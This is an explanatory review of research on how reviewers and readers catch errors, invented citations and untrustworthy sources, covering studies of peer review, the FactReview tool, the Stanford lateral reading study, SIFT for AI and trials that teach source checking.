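Cole and colleagues tested whether people notice errors like the impossible 18.1 per cent. They asked 260 volunteers, from medical students to professors, to examine the heart failure paper's tables and figures for discrepancies, defined as statements or results that can't both be true. The paper had 39 discrepancies. The volunteers missed 95.3 per cent of the opportunities to spot one, and 62 per cent of people found none.

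Half of the volunteers were medical students, and the typical volunteer spent about 20 minutes on the paper. More time and experience helped only slightly. Even volunteers who had published research and spent at least the typical amount of time found only 11.5 per cent of the discrepancies. The easiest one to find was a large difference between the two groups before treatment, and 82 per cent of readers missed it. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4.

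This catch rate is much lower than the *BMJ*'s, but the tasks were different. Planted errors such as biased randomisation are faults that reviewers know to look for, while most of the discrepancies were individual numbers that a reader would have to recalculate. Only 30 per cent of the volunteers said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many said they had been comparing the patient groups or looking for possible conclusions, which is how people normally read a study. A reviewer who wants to catch wrong arithmetic probably has to set aside time to redo the sums.

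More readers help to some extent. Cole and colleagues had already analysed the paper at length and knew of 37 discrepancies, and the volunteers found two more. If every discrepancy had the same 4.7 per cent chance of being noticed by each reader, 15 readers would have a better than even chance of catching any given one. But none of the 260 readers noticed the impossible heart failure score.

The worst problem was that the paper the volunteers read conflicted with another publication of the same data. The paper described an observational study of 391 patients, while the other publication had reported the data, with identical numbers, as a blinded randomised trial of 578 patients. Either description could look reasonable by itself, so a reader had to find the other publication to notice the problem.

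### What reviewers leave unchecked

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle citations and received 94 valid responses. Among the 30 reviewers, 76.7 per cent said they did not thoroughly check references, and 80 per cent said they had never suspected a fake one. This group is small, and people tend to describe their own habits favourably. Of all the respondents, 74.5 per cent thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

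Some invented references reach publication. Xu and colleagues used a program to compare 2.2 million citations with bibliographic databases and web search results. The citations came from 56,381 papers that AI and computer security conferences published between 2020 and 2025. The program flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, spread across 604 papers, or only 1.07 per cent of the total, although the share rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. Some of the reviewers who had never suspected a fake reference may never have received a manuscript containing one.

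The month of manual work was necessary because only about 29 per cent of the items the program flagged turned out to be definitely invalid. The program also compared only titles, so the 1.07 per cent figure leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

Such miscitations can last for decades. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short letter from the 1980s, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of these citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, while much opioid addiction begins at home. A reviewer has to open the letter to see that a citation has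 left this limit out.

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction, then surveyed another 203. The interviewees considered citation checking a low priority and chose which citations to check. They would delegate minor citations to AI and check the critical ones themselves. This is a sensible way to save time if the reviewer can tell which citations are critical. A citation of the opioid letter could easily seem minor, because a sentence about how rarely patients become addicted may look like routine background.

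Fang and colleagues read the reviewer guidelines of six leading AI and human-computer interaction conferences and found that none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Only the AI conference ICLR explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations. Meanwhile, the average number of references per paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, rose from about 15 in the 1980s to more than 80 in 2024.

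Reviewers also leave many claims in a paper's main text unjudged. Yue and colleagues asked ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience to list every checkable claim in a set of papers and decide whether the evidence supported it. The researchers then combined the students' lists with FactReview's. On average, the students had listed 68.3 per cent of the claims in the combined list. They marked 53.6 per cent of the claims they did list as "Unverified", meaning they didn't have enough evidence to decide.

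### Giving reviewers a checked list of claims

FactReview is an attempt to do this work for the reviewer. It extracts the claims from a paper, then sends each one to whichever of four AI agents can test it. One agent compares the claim with other literature and checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. The others redo derivations, inspect the code and examine the experimental design. If the paper's code is available, the system can also run it.

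Each claim then receives one of four labels. "Supported" means that the evidence is sufficient, and "Unverified" that there is too little of it. "Flawed" means that no reasonable explanation could justify the claim, while "Questioned" means that the paper's authors might be able to resolve the doubt. AI models judge the individual pieces of evidence, but an ordinary program assigns the label by fixed rules. It labels a claim "Supported" only if at least two-thirds of the checks that apply to the claim find sufficient support and no contradiction remains unresolved. When the researchers had an AI model apply the same rules instead, the share of problematic claims wrongly labelled "Supported" rose from 6.8 to 12.4 per cent.

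Running a paper's code can reveal problems that no reader of the paper could see. For the paper on 3D city scenes, FactReview generated the same scene twice, first with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both times, the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures, so the instruction had no effect on the textures in this test. Such evidence is hard to obtain, because only 28 of the 300 papers in the evaluation had code, and only eight of those yielded a usable result.

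The researchers then tested whether FactReview helps people. The same ten students reviewed 36 papers, mostly on machine learning and including eight written by AI. Each paper had three reviews by different students. One worked alone, one had a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one had a report from FactReview. The results per paper were:

| How the student worked | Known issues found | Minutes spent |
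|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| With Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| With FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

With FactReview, students found 68 per cent more issues in 74.1 per cent less time. That time includes reading the tool's report and checking its evidence, but not generating the report, which the researchers did beforehand. Every paper appeared in all three conditions, and the people who counted the issues didn't know which condition a review came from.

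The students had reviewing experience but were not senior specialists. A more experienced reviewer might find more than 5.6 issues alone, or take less than an hour and a half, and either would reduce the benefit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to reviewers with other levels of expertise.

It is less clear how many of the issues were real errors. Human annotators had confirmed each one, and when two of them labelled the same 500 claims separately, they agreed on 82.6 per cent. But an issue could be either "Flawed" or "Questioned", so some were doubts that the papers' authors might have been able to answer. The list also began with claims extracted by FactReview's software. Annotators removed bad entries and added claims the software had missed, but they may have overlooked some of the same things. If a student found a genuine problem that wasn't on the list,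 it didn't count. Codex had no part in making the list, and students who used it did better than those working alone, in about a third of the time, so FactReview's influence on the list can't explain the whole benefit of AI assistance.

Yue and colleagues don't give a catch rate for this experiment, but the published totals allow a rough estimate. Annotators identified 3,050 issues in the 300 papers. They had listed all the claims in only 60 papers, including the 36 test papers. The other 240 papers can account for at most 1,683 issues, because only 1,683 of their claims received a label other than "Unverified". The 60 papers therefore contain at least 1,367 issues, or about 23 each. If the 36 test papers were typical, students caught at most 25 per cent of the issues working alone, which is close to the results for medical reviewers, and at most 41 per cent with FactReview.

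FactReview's catch rate on the 60 papers was 77 per cent, so its average report must have contained at least 17 of the known issues. The students submitted an average of 9.4, at most slightly more than half of the problems listed for them. They may have judged some issues too minor or found the evidence unconvincing. Like Greenhalgh, they may also have stopped when they had enough for a review.

A tool can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. FactReview's reports covered 77.2 per cent of the confirmed issues that students had found alone, and missed the rest. A student who spent 25 minutes on a paper, including time reading and checking the tool's report, had little time left to look for anything else. The study counts the issues found in each condition but doesn't show whether students using FactReview still caught the kinds of problem it tends to miss, so a higher total could hide a drop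 in those.

Checking tools can also approve flawed claims. FactReview labelled 6.8 per cent of the problematic claims "Supported", and 8.4 per cent of those in AI-generated papers. Codex did worse, mislabelling 15.3 and 18.9 per cent respectively. But FactReview's report lists flawed claims first and supported ones last, so a reviewer in a hurry is least likely to re-examine the claims it wrongly approved.

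A much larger trial suggests that reviewers do notice such gaps. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In a voluntary survey, 46.6 per cent of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Slightly more, 49.4 per cent, agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey recorded opinions about the reviews and did not count known errors. Because each submission also had human reviews, a point the AI missed could still reach the people making the decision. In the FactReview experiment, by contrast, the student who read the tool's report was the only person writing the review.

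## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites

Professional fact-checkers, who verify claims for news organisations, tend to leave an unfamiliar page within seconds and look up its publisher, whereas peer reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. The main evidence for this habit comes from a small study at Stanford University, in which fact-checkers judged websites more accurately than historians and students did.

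Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people evaluate live websites. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations. Ten were historians with PhDs and university or college posts, whose training centres on asking who wrote a document and why. The remaining 25 were first-year students at Stanford, which rejected 95 per cent of its applicants in 2016. Participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, and they had five or ten minutes for each task. The researchers repeatedly told them to do whatever they normally would, including opening new tabs and leaving the page. The journal version, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), covers the same people and three tasks.

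### The three tasks

In the first task, participants had up to five minutes on each of two websites to judge how far to trust it on bullying. One belongs to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other belongs to the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members.

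In an article on its website, the College advises schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils. The page has a logo, an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, and it looks like ordinary medical advice unless the reader knows that the College campaigns against homosexuality and that gay pupils are more likely than others to be bullied. Participants scored two points for a specific and correct description of each organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two were equally trustworthy.

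In the second task, participants judged a minimumwage.com article that used Denmark as a warning that higher wages would mean higher food prices and fewer jobs. The website's "About" page names its sponsor as the Employment Policies Institute, supposedly a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both, but neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website mentions it. Participants had to name the firm to get the top score of 4. If they hadn't reached the institute's website after five minutes, the researchers told them that somebody else was paying for minimumwage.com and gave them three more minutes to find out who.

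For the third task, participants read a short printed news story about *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit by nine school pupils against the state's rules on teacher tenure. They had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Participants scored 1 if they found Welch's name only on a questionable website, and 4 if they confirmed it with a reliable source and at least one other.

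These are the average scores and times:

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's website, score out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy's website, score out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum-wage website, score out of 4 before the hint | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Lawsuit, score out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to leave the College's first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
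| Time to find the institute behind the minimum-wage website | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Time to find the public relations firm, among those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable than the College. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. All ten fact-checkers found the public relations firm, but only six historians and ten students did, so the times for finding it understate the gap between the groups.

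The students were fastest on the lawsuit. One found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a partisan website run by a teachers' federation and stopped searching. The name was right, but the student hadn't checked whether the website was trustworthy. A fact-checker, Checker D, took 50 seconds to find the same name on Wikipedia and then confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

The working paper probably reports the wrong test statistic for the lawsuit task. The statistic measures how far the three groups' scores differ, and the paper gives it as 27.5, the same figure as for the College's website. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads for the lawsuit gives a value nearer 6, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. This doesn't undermine the separate comparison showing that fact-checkers beat students, but only close reading is likely to find such an error.

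### Lateral reading, step by step

Checker C spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching Google for its name. He opened the Wikipedia article, which describes the College as a socially conservative association founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The article's references included a *Boston Globe* story and reports by two civil rights organisations.

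After a minute and twenty seconds, he went back to the article on bullying and stopped at the words "no group should be singled out". He said this was often code for pupils who are more likely to be bullied, such as gay pupils and students of colour, and that he would never have known this from the article alone. He understood the phrase only after learning who had written it, and he reached his verdict in under two minutes.

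Most of the fact-checkers worked in a similar way, and their habits amount to this procedure:

1. Take bearings before reading the article, by asking what kind of organisation published it. Wineburg and McGrew borrow the term from navigation, because hikers in an unfamiliar forest use a compass before they set off.
2. Open a new browser tab and search for the publisher. Quotation marks keep the words of its name together, and adding a word such as "funding" helps to find pages by other people.
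3. Read the search results before clicking on any of them. The web addresses and snippets often show which pages come from the publisher itself, its opponents or an independent news organisation. The researchers call this click restraint.
4. Open the best results in separate tabs and search within each page for the relevant name.
5. Confirm an important finding in a second source.
6. Return to the original article and read it closely, if it still seems worth the time.

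Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on step 3 in the lawsuit task. She skipped the first three results, all connected to Welch's organisation, and opened Wikipedia and articles from three news organisations. This is partly why the fact-checkers were slower than the students on that task.

Checker A combined steps 4 and 5 when she judged the minimum-wage website. She looked at the article for six seconds, found the institute's name on the "About" page and opened its website, where she called the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful". She then searched for the institute, passed over the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a reference site that describes the institute as one of several front groups. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. To check this, she opened the radio story that SourceWatch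 cited and searched the page for the institute's name. A little over two minutes after starting, she had confirmed the claim and returned to minimumwage.com.

As part of her source check, she had checked a citation on SourceWatch, but she hadn't tested what the original article said about Denmark.

### Why careful reading failed the historians

The historians knew that it matters who wrote a document, but they made the mistake of relying on the page itself to tell them. Historian M trusted the College's article because a doctor had signed it and it cited expert opinions, and she never left the first page to check either. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, mostly as a reason to trust the article. One said the footnotes looked like "perfectly credible sources".

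A closer look at the list might have made them less confident. Six of the ten references were to journal articles, but the others were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group. Still, they wouldn't have learned much about the College even from a perfect list, because anyone can cite a respected journal.

Wineburg and McGrew compare this mistake to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging what something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. People treated the page as medical research because of how it looked. Some students gave even weaker reasons. One preferred the College because its article had more information about bullying, and another liked the layout and the lack of advertisements.

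The College stated its views openly on the same website, though. In Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, Wineburg remarks that it was "extremely easy to see" what the organisation stood for. Historian H worked it out by opening the College's list of resources, where he recognised a link to an evangelical organisation. In this task, part of the problem was that people read one page carefully and ignored the site's other pages. The minimum-wage website shows the need for outside checking more clearly, because no amount of reading on either website would have revealed the public relations firm.

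Some historians searched the web without success. Historian K typed the website's name with a space in the middle and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", found nothing useful and went back to the original website to assess its research. A poor search can also do harm, since some people who look up a false story become more convinced of it.

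Historian N lost time on the lawsuit by looking for the primary source, as historians learn to do. He spent nearly three minutes in the original court document, which was genuine and authoritative but never mentions Welch, so it couldn't answer the question.

### How far the result reaches

The differences on the first two tasks are too large to dismiss easily as chance, but their cause is less clear. The fact-checkers averaged 34 years old and the historians 47, while the students were 18 or 19. Fact-checkers also work mainly on screens, while most historians still do their research in print archives. The fact-checkers knew far more about online publishers, so when Checker A saw SourceWatch in a list of results, she knew it was worth opening. A beginner using the same method might not have chosen it.

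Two historians, H and S, left pages quickly and investigated the publishers, much as the fact-checkers did. Their success suggests that this method, called lateral reading, helps people who aren't fact-checkers, but they are only two people, and they chose the method themselves. Trials that teach lateral reading to some students and not to others give better evidence of whether the method itself helps.

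The scoring also favours the fact-checkers' way of working. On the lawsuit task, a participant who found the right name on a partisan website scored 1 out of 4, so the score measured how well people verified the answer as well as whether they found it. This is reasonable, but it isn't the same as measuring accuracy. McGrew, one of the two people who tested the scoring for consistency, had helped run the sessions, so she could have known which group a participant belonged to. The two scorers did agree 92 per cent of the time on the quarter of the data used for this test.

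Wineburg and McGrew accept that everyone would have done better with an hour for each task. They defend the study's time limits because people usually spend seconds or minutes on a web page, but someone who has to approve a report before a company acts on it may well have an hour.

A bigger limitation is that the tasks rewarded people for identifying a publisher or funder, and nobody had to check whether the minimum-wage article was right about Denmark. *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI* (Breakstone, 2025) reproduces part of that article, which gives the price of a Big Mac as $5.60 in Denmark and $4.80 in the United States, a difference of 17 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but knowing that a restaurant lobbyist paid for the article doesn't show whether the prices are right or whether wages explain the gap.

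Fact-checkers could also stop once they had identified the publisher. Wineburg and McGrew call close reading of a digital source "a colossal waste of time" when the reader doesn't yet know whether to trust it. This is good advice for someone choosing between web pages, who can drop one and open another, but it is less useful to someone reviewing a 200-claim report. If one of the report's sources turns out to be a front group, the reviewer has reason to doubt the claims that rest on it but still has to check the others.

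### A report with no author

In Breakstone's presentation, the fact-checkers' first question is "Who is behind the information?" Wineburg and Ziv (2025) argue in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential* that information is always "authored by someone, somewhere, for some purpose". The fact-checkers' question is hard to apply to an AI research report. A reviewer can look up the company that built the system, but the results will be the same for every report the system produces, and for the true and false sentences within each one.

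Looking up the organisation that published the report doesn't solve the problem either. A search would have shown that Deloitte is a well-known, reputable firm, but its report still cited an invented book.

Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT routine, and Sam Wineburg nevertheless think that the fact-checkers' approach still applies. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield recalls that they sent the final pages of their book *Verified* to the publisher a week before ChatGPT came out in 2022, then begged to add six pages about AI. Oregon State University quotes their argument that gathering context becomes more necessary "when the prose on the other side is crafted by a convincing machine". Caulfield explains in an interview with Young (2023), *How to Help Students Avoid Getting Duped Online*, that this is because readers can no longer learn anything from a scholarly tone and footnotes.

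In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) give an example that supports checking outside sources. A chatbot told one of them that an unknown British soldier had started the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution, and that two or three British soldiers had died there. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died. Neither statement sounds suspicious to someone who doesn't know the history, so advice to look out for anything "fishy" wouldn't help, but searching for an account of the battle would. That search checks a claim, though, and the Stanford study mainly tested checks of sources.

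The source check is still useful because AI research reports cite publishers. The reviewer can treat each cited organisation as the fact-checkers treated the College. Caulfield makes a similar point by comparison with the post. If a mailman delivered a flyer about oil profits, nobody would ask him what he knows about the oil industry. The system that wrote an AI research report is like the mailman, so the reviewer needs to find out where the claim came from.

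This takes less time than checking every claim, since one search covers all the claims that cite the same publisher. At the 80 seconds Checker C spent before returning to the College's article, checking 40 unfamiliar publishers would take about 53 minutes. But some AI answers have no sources to look up. According to Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, Caulfield calls such an answer an "information smoothie" because its ingredients can't be traced. Readers may not mind the missing sources. When Wineburg and Ziv asked students in a pilot study to evaluate a ChatGPT answer without sources, some praised its detail and completeness, much as the Stanford student had praised the College for giving more information.

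Caulfield used to tell people that "the SIFT of AI is SIFT", but he has since changed his mind about how much of the old routine to keep. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he proposes starting with the claim every time. The reader first puts the claim to an AI system, then asks for the evidence on each side, then for better sources, and finally opens those sources to check whether the system has presented them accurately.

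The reader first gives an AI system the claim, then asks it for the evidence on each side and then for better sources, and finally opens those sources to check whether the system described them accurately.

With an AI system, readers can also check sources before clicking on anything. Caulfield's *Look before you leap* gives the example of a person wondering whether vitamin K helps with eczema. An ordinary search returns a mixture of research papers, blogs and shops selling skin cream, and a hurried reader may mistake a shop for a medical site. The reader can instead ask an AI system for the views of reputable medical associations, or whether a particular journal is well respected. This is convenient, but the reader is then relying on an AI system's opinion of the source, whereas the fact-checkers relied on pages by third parties.

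Caulfield describes the new routine as a draft and says he wishes he had the resources to test it. He has run more than a thousand trials of follow-up questions, and reports in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers. He scored the answers with an automatic grader he had built himself, so this is weak evidence that they became more accurate. The Stanford study can't provide better evidence for the routine, because its fact-checkers used a search engine and judged the results themselves.

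### When a good source is misreported

The most serious objection to relying on source checks is that an AI system can misreport a trustworthy source. Laflen (2026) gives an example in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*. Laflen asked Google's Gemini to use real sources to write a paper arguing that buildings should no longer have stairs. Gemini listed three references, to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Safety Council and the World Health Organization (WHO).

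All three organisations are real and relevant, so a reviewer who looked up only the publishers would have approved every reference. But the first two documents don't exist as Gemini cited them. The third is a real WHO report on disability, but it doesn't call for removing stairs or suggest that lifts and ramps could replace them. Checking each citation would reveal all three problems.

Laflen concludes that close reading can't establish whether a cited source exists or whether a chatbot has interpreted it correctly. This is right, but a careful reader can still see that Gemini's paper, as Laflen prints it, doesn't connect any sentence to a particular source. The references appear only in a list at the end, and the paper mentions "numerous studies" on the dangers of stairs without naming one.

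For Laflen, lateral reading includes checking that a text's sources exist and support its claims. This is broader than what the Stanford fact-checkers mostly did, which matters when someone recommends lateral reading for AI reports.

Laflen's own students also used a third kind of outside check. They asked ChatGPT to define terms about electronic waste and compared its answers with three to five other definitions online. Most of the answers were accurate, but one student who asked about "end of use" found that ChatGPT had largely described "end of life", a similar term with a different meaning. She hadn't known either term and had no cited source to open, so she found the error through a claim search.

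People misreport good sources too, as the College in the Stanford study did. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that it had taken language from his book out of context to support its ideology. Checking Collins's credentials would only have made the College's use of his book more persuasive, but a search for the College could turn up his public complaint. When an AI system misreports a book in a new report, the book's author probably hasn't seen the report or objected to it, so the reviewer has to open the book.

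## Whether lateral reading can be taught

Teachers can get students to check outside sources far more often, but many students still don't do it after several weeks of lessons, and the benefit of short training may disappear within two weeks. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which people judged websites, social media posts and news stories. Only a few trials have used text written by AI.

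The Stanford study couldn't separate the fact-checkers' method from their experience, but trials that teach the method to ordinary students can.

### Fact-checking lessons in a civics course

*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared two groups of first-year students taking the same civics course at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. In some sections, 136 students had lessons in lateral reading, while 94 students in other sections followed the normal syllabus. Each of the four instructors taught both kinds of section, and the two groups scored almost the same on a test beforehand.

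The lessons covered four "moves" devised by Mike Caulfield, one of the researchers. Students learned to look for trusted work on a claim, find the original version, investigate the source, and start again if a search wasn't helping. The first three moves roughly match the claim search, the citation check and the source check, so the course went beyond what the Stanford fact-checkers had mainly done. Instructors also showed students specific techniques, such as searching Google News for other coverage, using a photograph to find its original, and adding "Wikipedia" to a search for a publisher.

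Students had three class sessions on the moves in weeks 4 and 5, then three more in weeks 7 and 8 to practise on material about immigration. They also had three homework assignments. In week 10, they took a four-problem test and could search the web as they worked. One problem was a photograph that supposedly showed flowers deformed by radiation near the Fukushima nuclear plant. Another was a clinic's article promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment. Some of the problems used trustworthy material, such as a news story about a school district that armed its students with rocks, so a student who distrusted everything would get those wrong.

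Students rated how far they trusted each item and explained why. They scored 1 if they only reacted to what was on the page, 3 if they looked elsewhere but reached the wrong verdict, and 4 if they looked elsewhere and got it right. These are the percentages who scored 4:

| Problem | Taught students, before | Taught students, after | Other students, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5 | 28.7 | 1.1 |
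| Evidence from an interested organisation | 1.5 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Science or health article | 2.2 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| News story | 2.2 | 43.7 | 1.1 |

The lessons worked, since almost no students in the other sections scored 4 on any problem. But the taught students scored 4 on an average of only 1.07 of the four problems, and 39 per cent of them never scored 4. Those who scored 4 at least once did so on fewer than two problems on average.

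The students did worst on the problem closest to a reviewer's source check. They were given either a political group's tweet about gun owners' opinions or a mining association's video about coal technology, and had to work out how much the organisation's interests mattered. A reviewer with the students' success rate across the whole test would correctly investigate about 11 of the 40 unfamiliar publishers in a long AI research report. A professional would probably do better, because the students got credit for completing the test whether or not their answers were right.

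Practice may have helped. Students who scored 4 at least once had attempted an average of 2.23 homework assignments, compared with 1.81 for students who never scored 4. Brodsky and colleagues point out, however, that the more diligent students may also have attended more classes. The instructor also made a difference, as one instructor's students did noticeably better than another's.

The students were poor judges of their own habits. Before the course, they said they used these checks between "sometimes" and "often", although only 7 per cent scored 4 on any problem. Their answers also did not predict who would benefit from the lessons, since the taught students who later scored 4 at least once had reported no more checking beforehand than those who never scored 4. An organisation would therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they check sources.

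### Leaving the page and still getting it wrong

*Measuring what matters* describes a biology teacher's ninth-grade classes, which had five hour-long lessons on evaluating online information. Before and after the lessons, students judged websites that rejected the scientific consensus on climate change and had backing from the fossil fuel industry. The number of responses that showed an attempt to investigate the source outside the website rose from 8 of 109 to 67. These counts measure attempts, and a student can look elsewhere and still misunderstand what they find.

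Some of these pupils still decided that the website was credible, and a few gave its funding from large companies such as Exxon Mobil as a reason to trust it, when that funding should have worried them. The researchers had no control group because they were studying the test questions, not the lessons, but the example shows why counting searches can overstate how well people check.

The lessons did change pupils' minds about where to look. In one question, pupils chose between a Wikipedia article with more than 200 references and a personal page on Duke University's website that reproduced a National Rifle Association leaflet. A parallel version was about animal testing. The share who chose Wikipedia for the right reasons rose from 6 to 59 per cent. This change is useful because the Stanford fact-checkers often started with Wikipedia, while teachers and librarians have taught many students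 to avoid it.

### The average of 64 studies

A single course may owe its results to good teachers or an easy test. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. All the studies taught people to assess the credibility of sources, and their tests ranged from essays to multiple-choice questions. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

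*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>T</sub> − *M*<sub>C</sub>) / *s*

Here *M*<sub>T</sub> is the trained group's average score, *M*<sub>C</sub> is the control group's, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary within the groups. *J* is a correction that matters only in small studies. A *g* of 0 means training made no difference on average, and a *g* of 1 means it raised the average by one standard deviation.

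The overall effect was *g* = 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 66 per cent of untrained people, compared with 50 per cent if the training had no effect.

A high *g* doesn't necessarily mean that people became good at the task. In the civics course, the average score on the four problems was 2.22 for taught students and 1.15 for the control group, with a standard deviation of about 0.73. This gives a *g* of about 1.45, which is very large for this kind of research, but the taught students fully solved only about one problem in four. Nearly everyone in the control group scored close to 1, so the scores varied little and any improvement was large relative to that variation.

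Results also differed greatly between studies. Fendt and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval of −0.33 to 1.17, the range in which they would expect the result of a new, similar study to fall. An organisation that sets up its own course could therefore see a large improvement, no improvement or a slight decline.

#### How lateral reading compares

Fourteen of the studies taught lateral reading, with an average *g* of 0.55. The others taught one of three older approaches: questioning who wrote a document and why, comparing several documents, or analysing texts as historians do. The averages for these approaches ranged from 0.35 to 0.42.

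Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading works best, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. When they compared it with the other three approaches combined, the *p*-value was .093. If the approaches were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear about 9 times in 100. The researchers counted the difference as significant because they had set their threshold at 10 per cent, but it would not be significant at the 5 per cent threshold used in most psychology studies.

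The evidence suggests that training changes how people search more than how well they judge credibility. Across all four approaches, the effect size (*g*) was 0.51 for search behaviour and 0.29 for judgements of credibility. The pupils who were reassured by Exxon Mobil's money would have improved in search behaviour but not in judgement.

Training had its largest effect on university graduates, with a *g* of 0.78. This is encouraging for organisations whose reviewers are mostly graduates, but the estimate is based on only six results. The average effect was 0.55 in studies that let people search the open internet during training, compared with 0.38 in those that used no digital technology.

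#### Reasons for caution

The true average may be lower than 0.42, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. One correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues think such bias is unlikely overall. However, just over half of the results they collected were statistically significant, while they estimated that the share would be only 16 per cent among all tests run, published or not. A gap this large usually means that some unfavourable results are missing.

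The meta-analysis also left out studies that only taught people to check claims, so it can't show how well people learn to do a claim search. It doesn't measure whether they learn to notice when a report misstates a respectable source it cites.

### Suspicion and discernment

Training can also teach people to look for warning signs in the text itself. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports the most direct comparison of this approach with outside checking. In an online experiment whose plans were registered in advance, 1,336 people received one of five kinds of training or none. One kind taught them to look for cues in the content, such as unusual formatting, and another taught them to consult outside sources, for instance by reading laterally or searching for the origin of an image.

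People who learned about content cues became more sceptical of false news, but also of true news. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed less of the false news and more of the true news. The difference matters for discernment, as some invented ratings show:

| | Belief in true stories, out of 10 | Belief in false stories, out of 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
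| Content cues | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Outside sources | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

In this example, the content-cue group would score best on a test containing only false stories because they doubt more stories overall, but they are no better than untrained people at telling true from false. A reviewer who doubted more claims in an AI research report would likewise catch more errors and flag more correct claims as wrong.

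This experiment is not a fair test of all close reading. Looking for odd formatting only judges a report's appearance, but close reading can also find real problems, such as two tables that contradict each other. Cues such as formatting are likely to help even less with AI research reports, which usually look polished.

*Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026), a second experiment, found a similar advantage for attention to sources. Participants received separate tips and then saw social media posts. Only tips about the source of a post helped them tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones, and tips that encouraged general scepticism did not. But the researchers explain that the source was a very good guide to accuracy in their set of posts. It is a much poorer guide when an AI system misreports a respectable source.

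People may also skip checking when they trust a source. In an experiment described in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, a pop-up taught participants to read laterally and to look through search results before clicking. Only 20 per cent used these techniques when they didn't know the source of a post, and 6.7 per cent when they trusted it. Checking trusted sources less makes sense when judging a source, but a reviewer with the same habit would rarely open a citation to an organisation like the World Health Organization.

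The same experiment included two similarly worded posts about one scientific article, from BBC News and the *Daily Mail*. About 91 per cent of participants judged the BBC's post correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the *Daily Mail*'s. The less trusted name therefore led some people to reject sound information.

### Source checks and claim searches in Germany

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search online for evidence about specific claims, and a control group learned neither.

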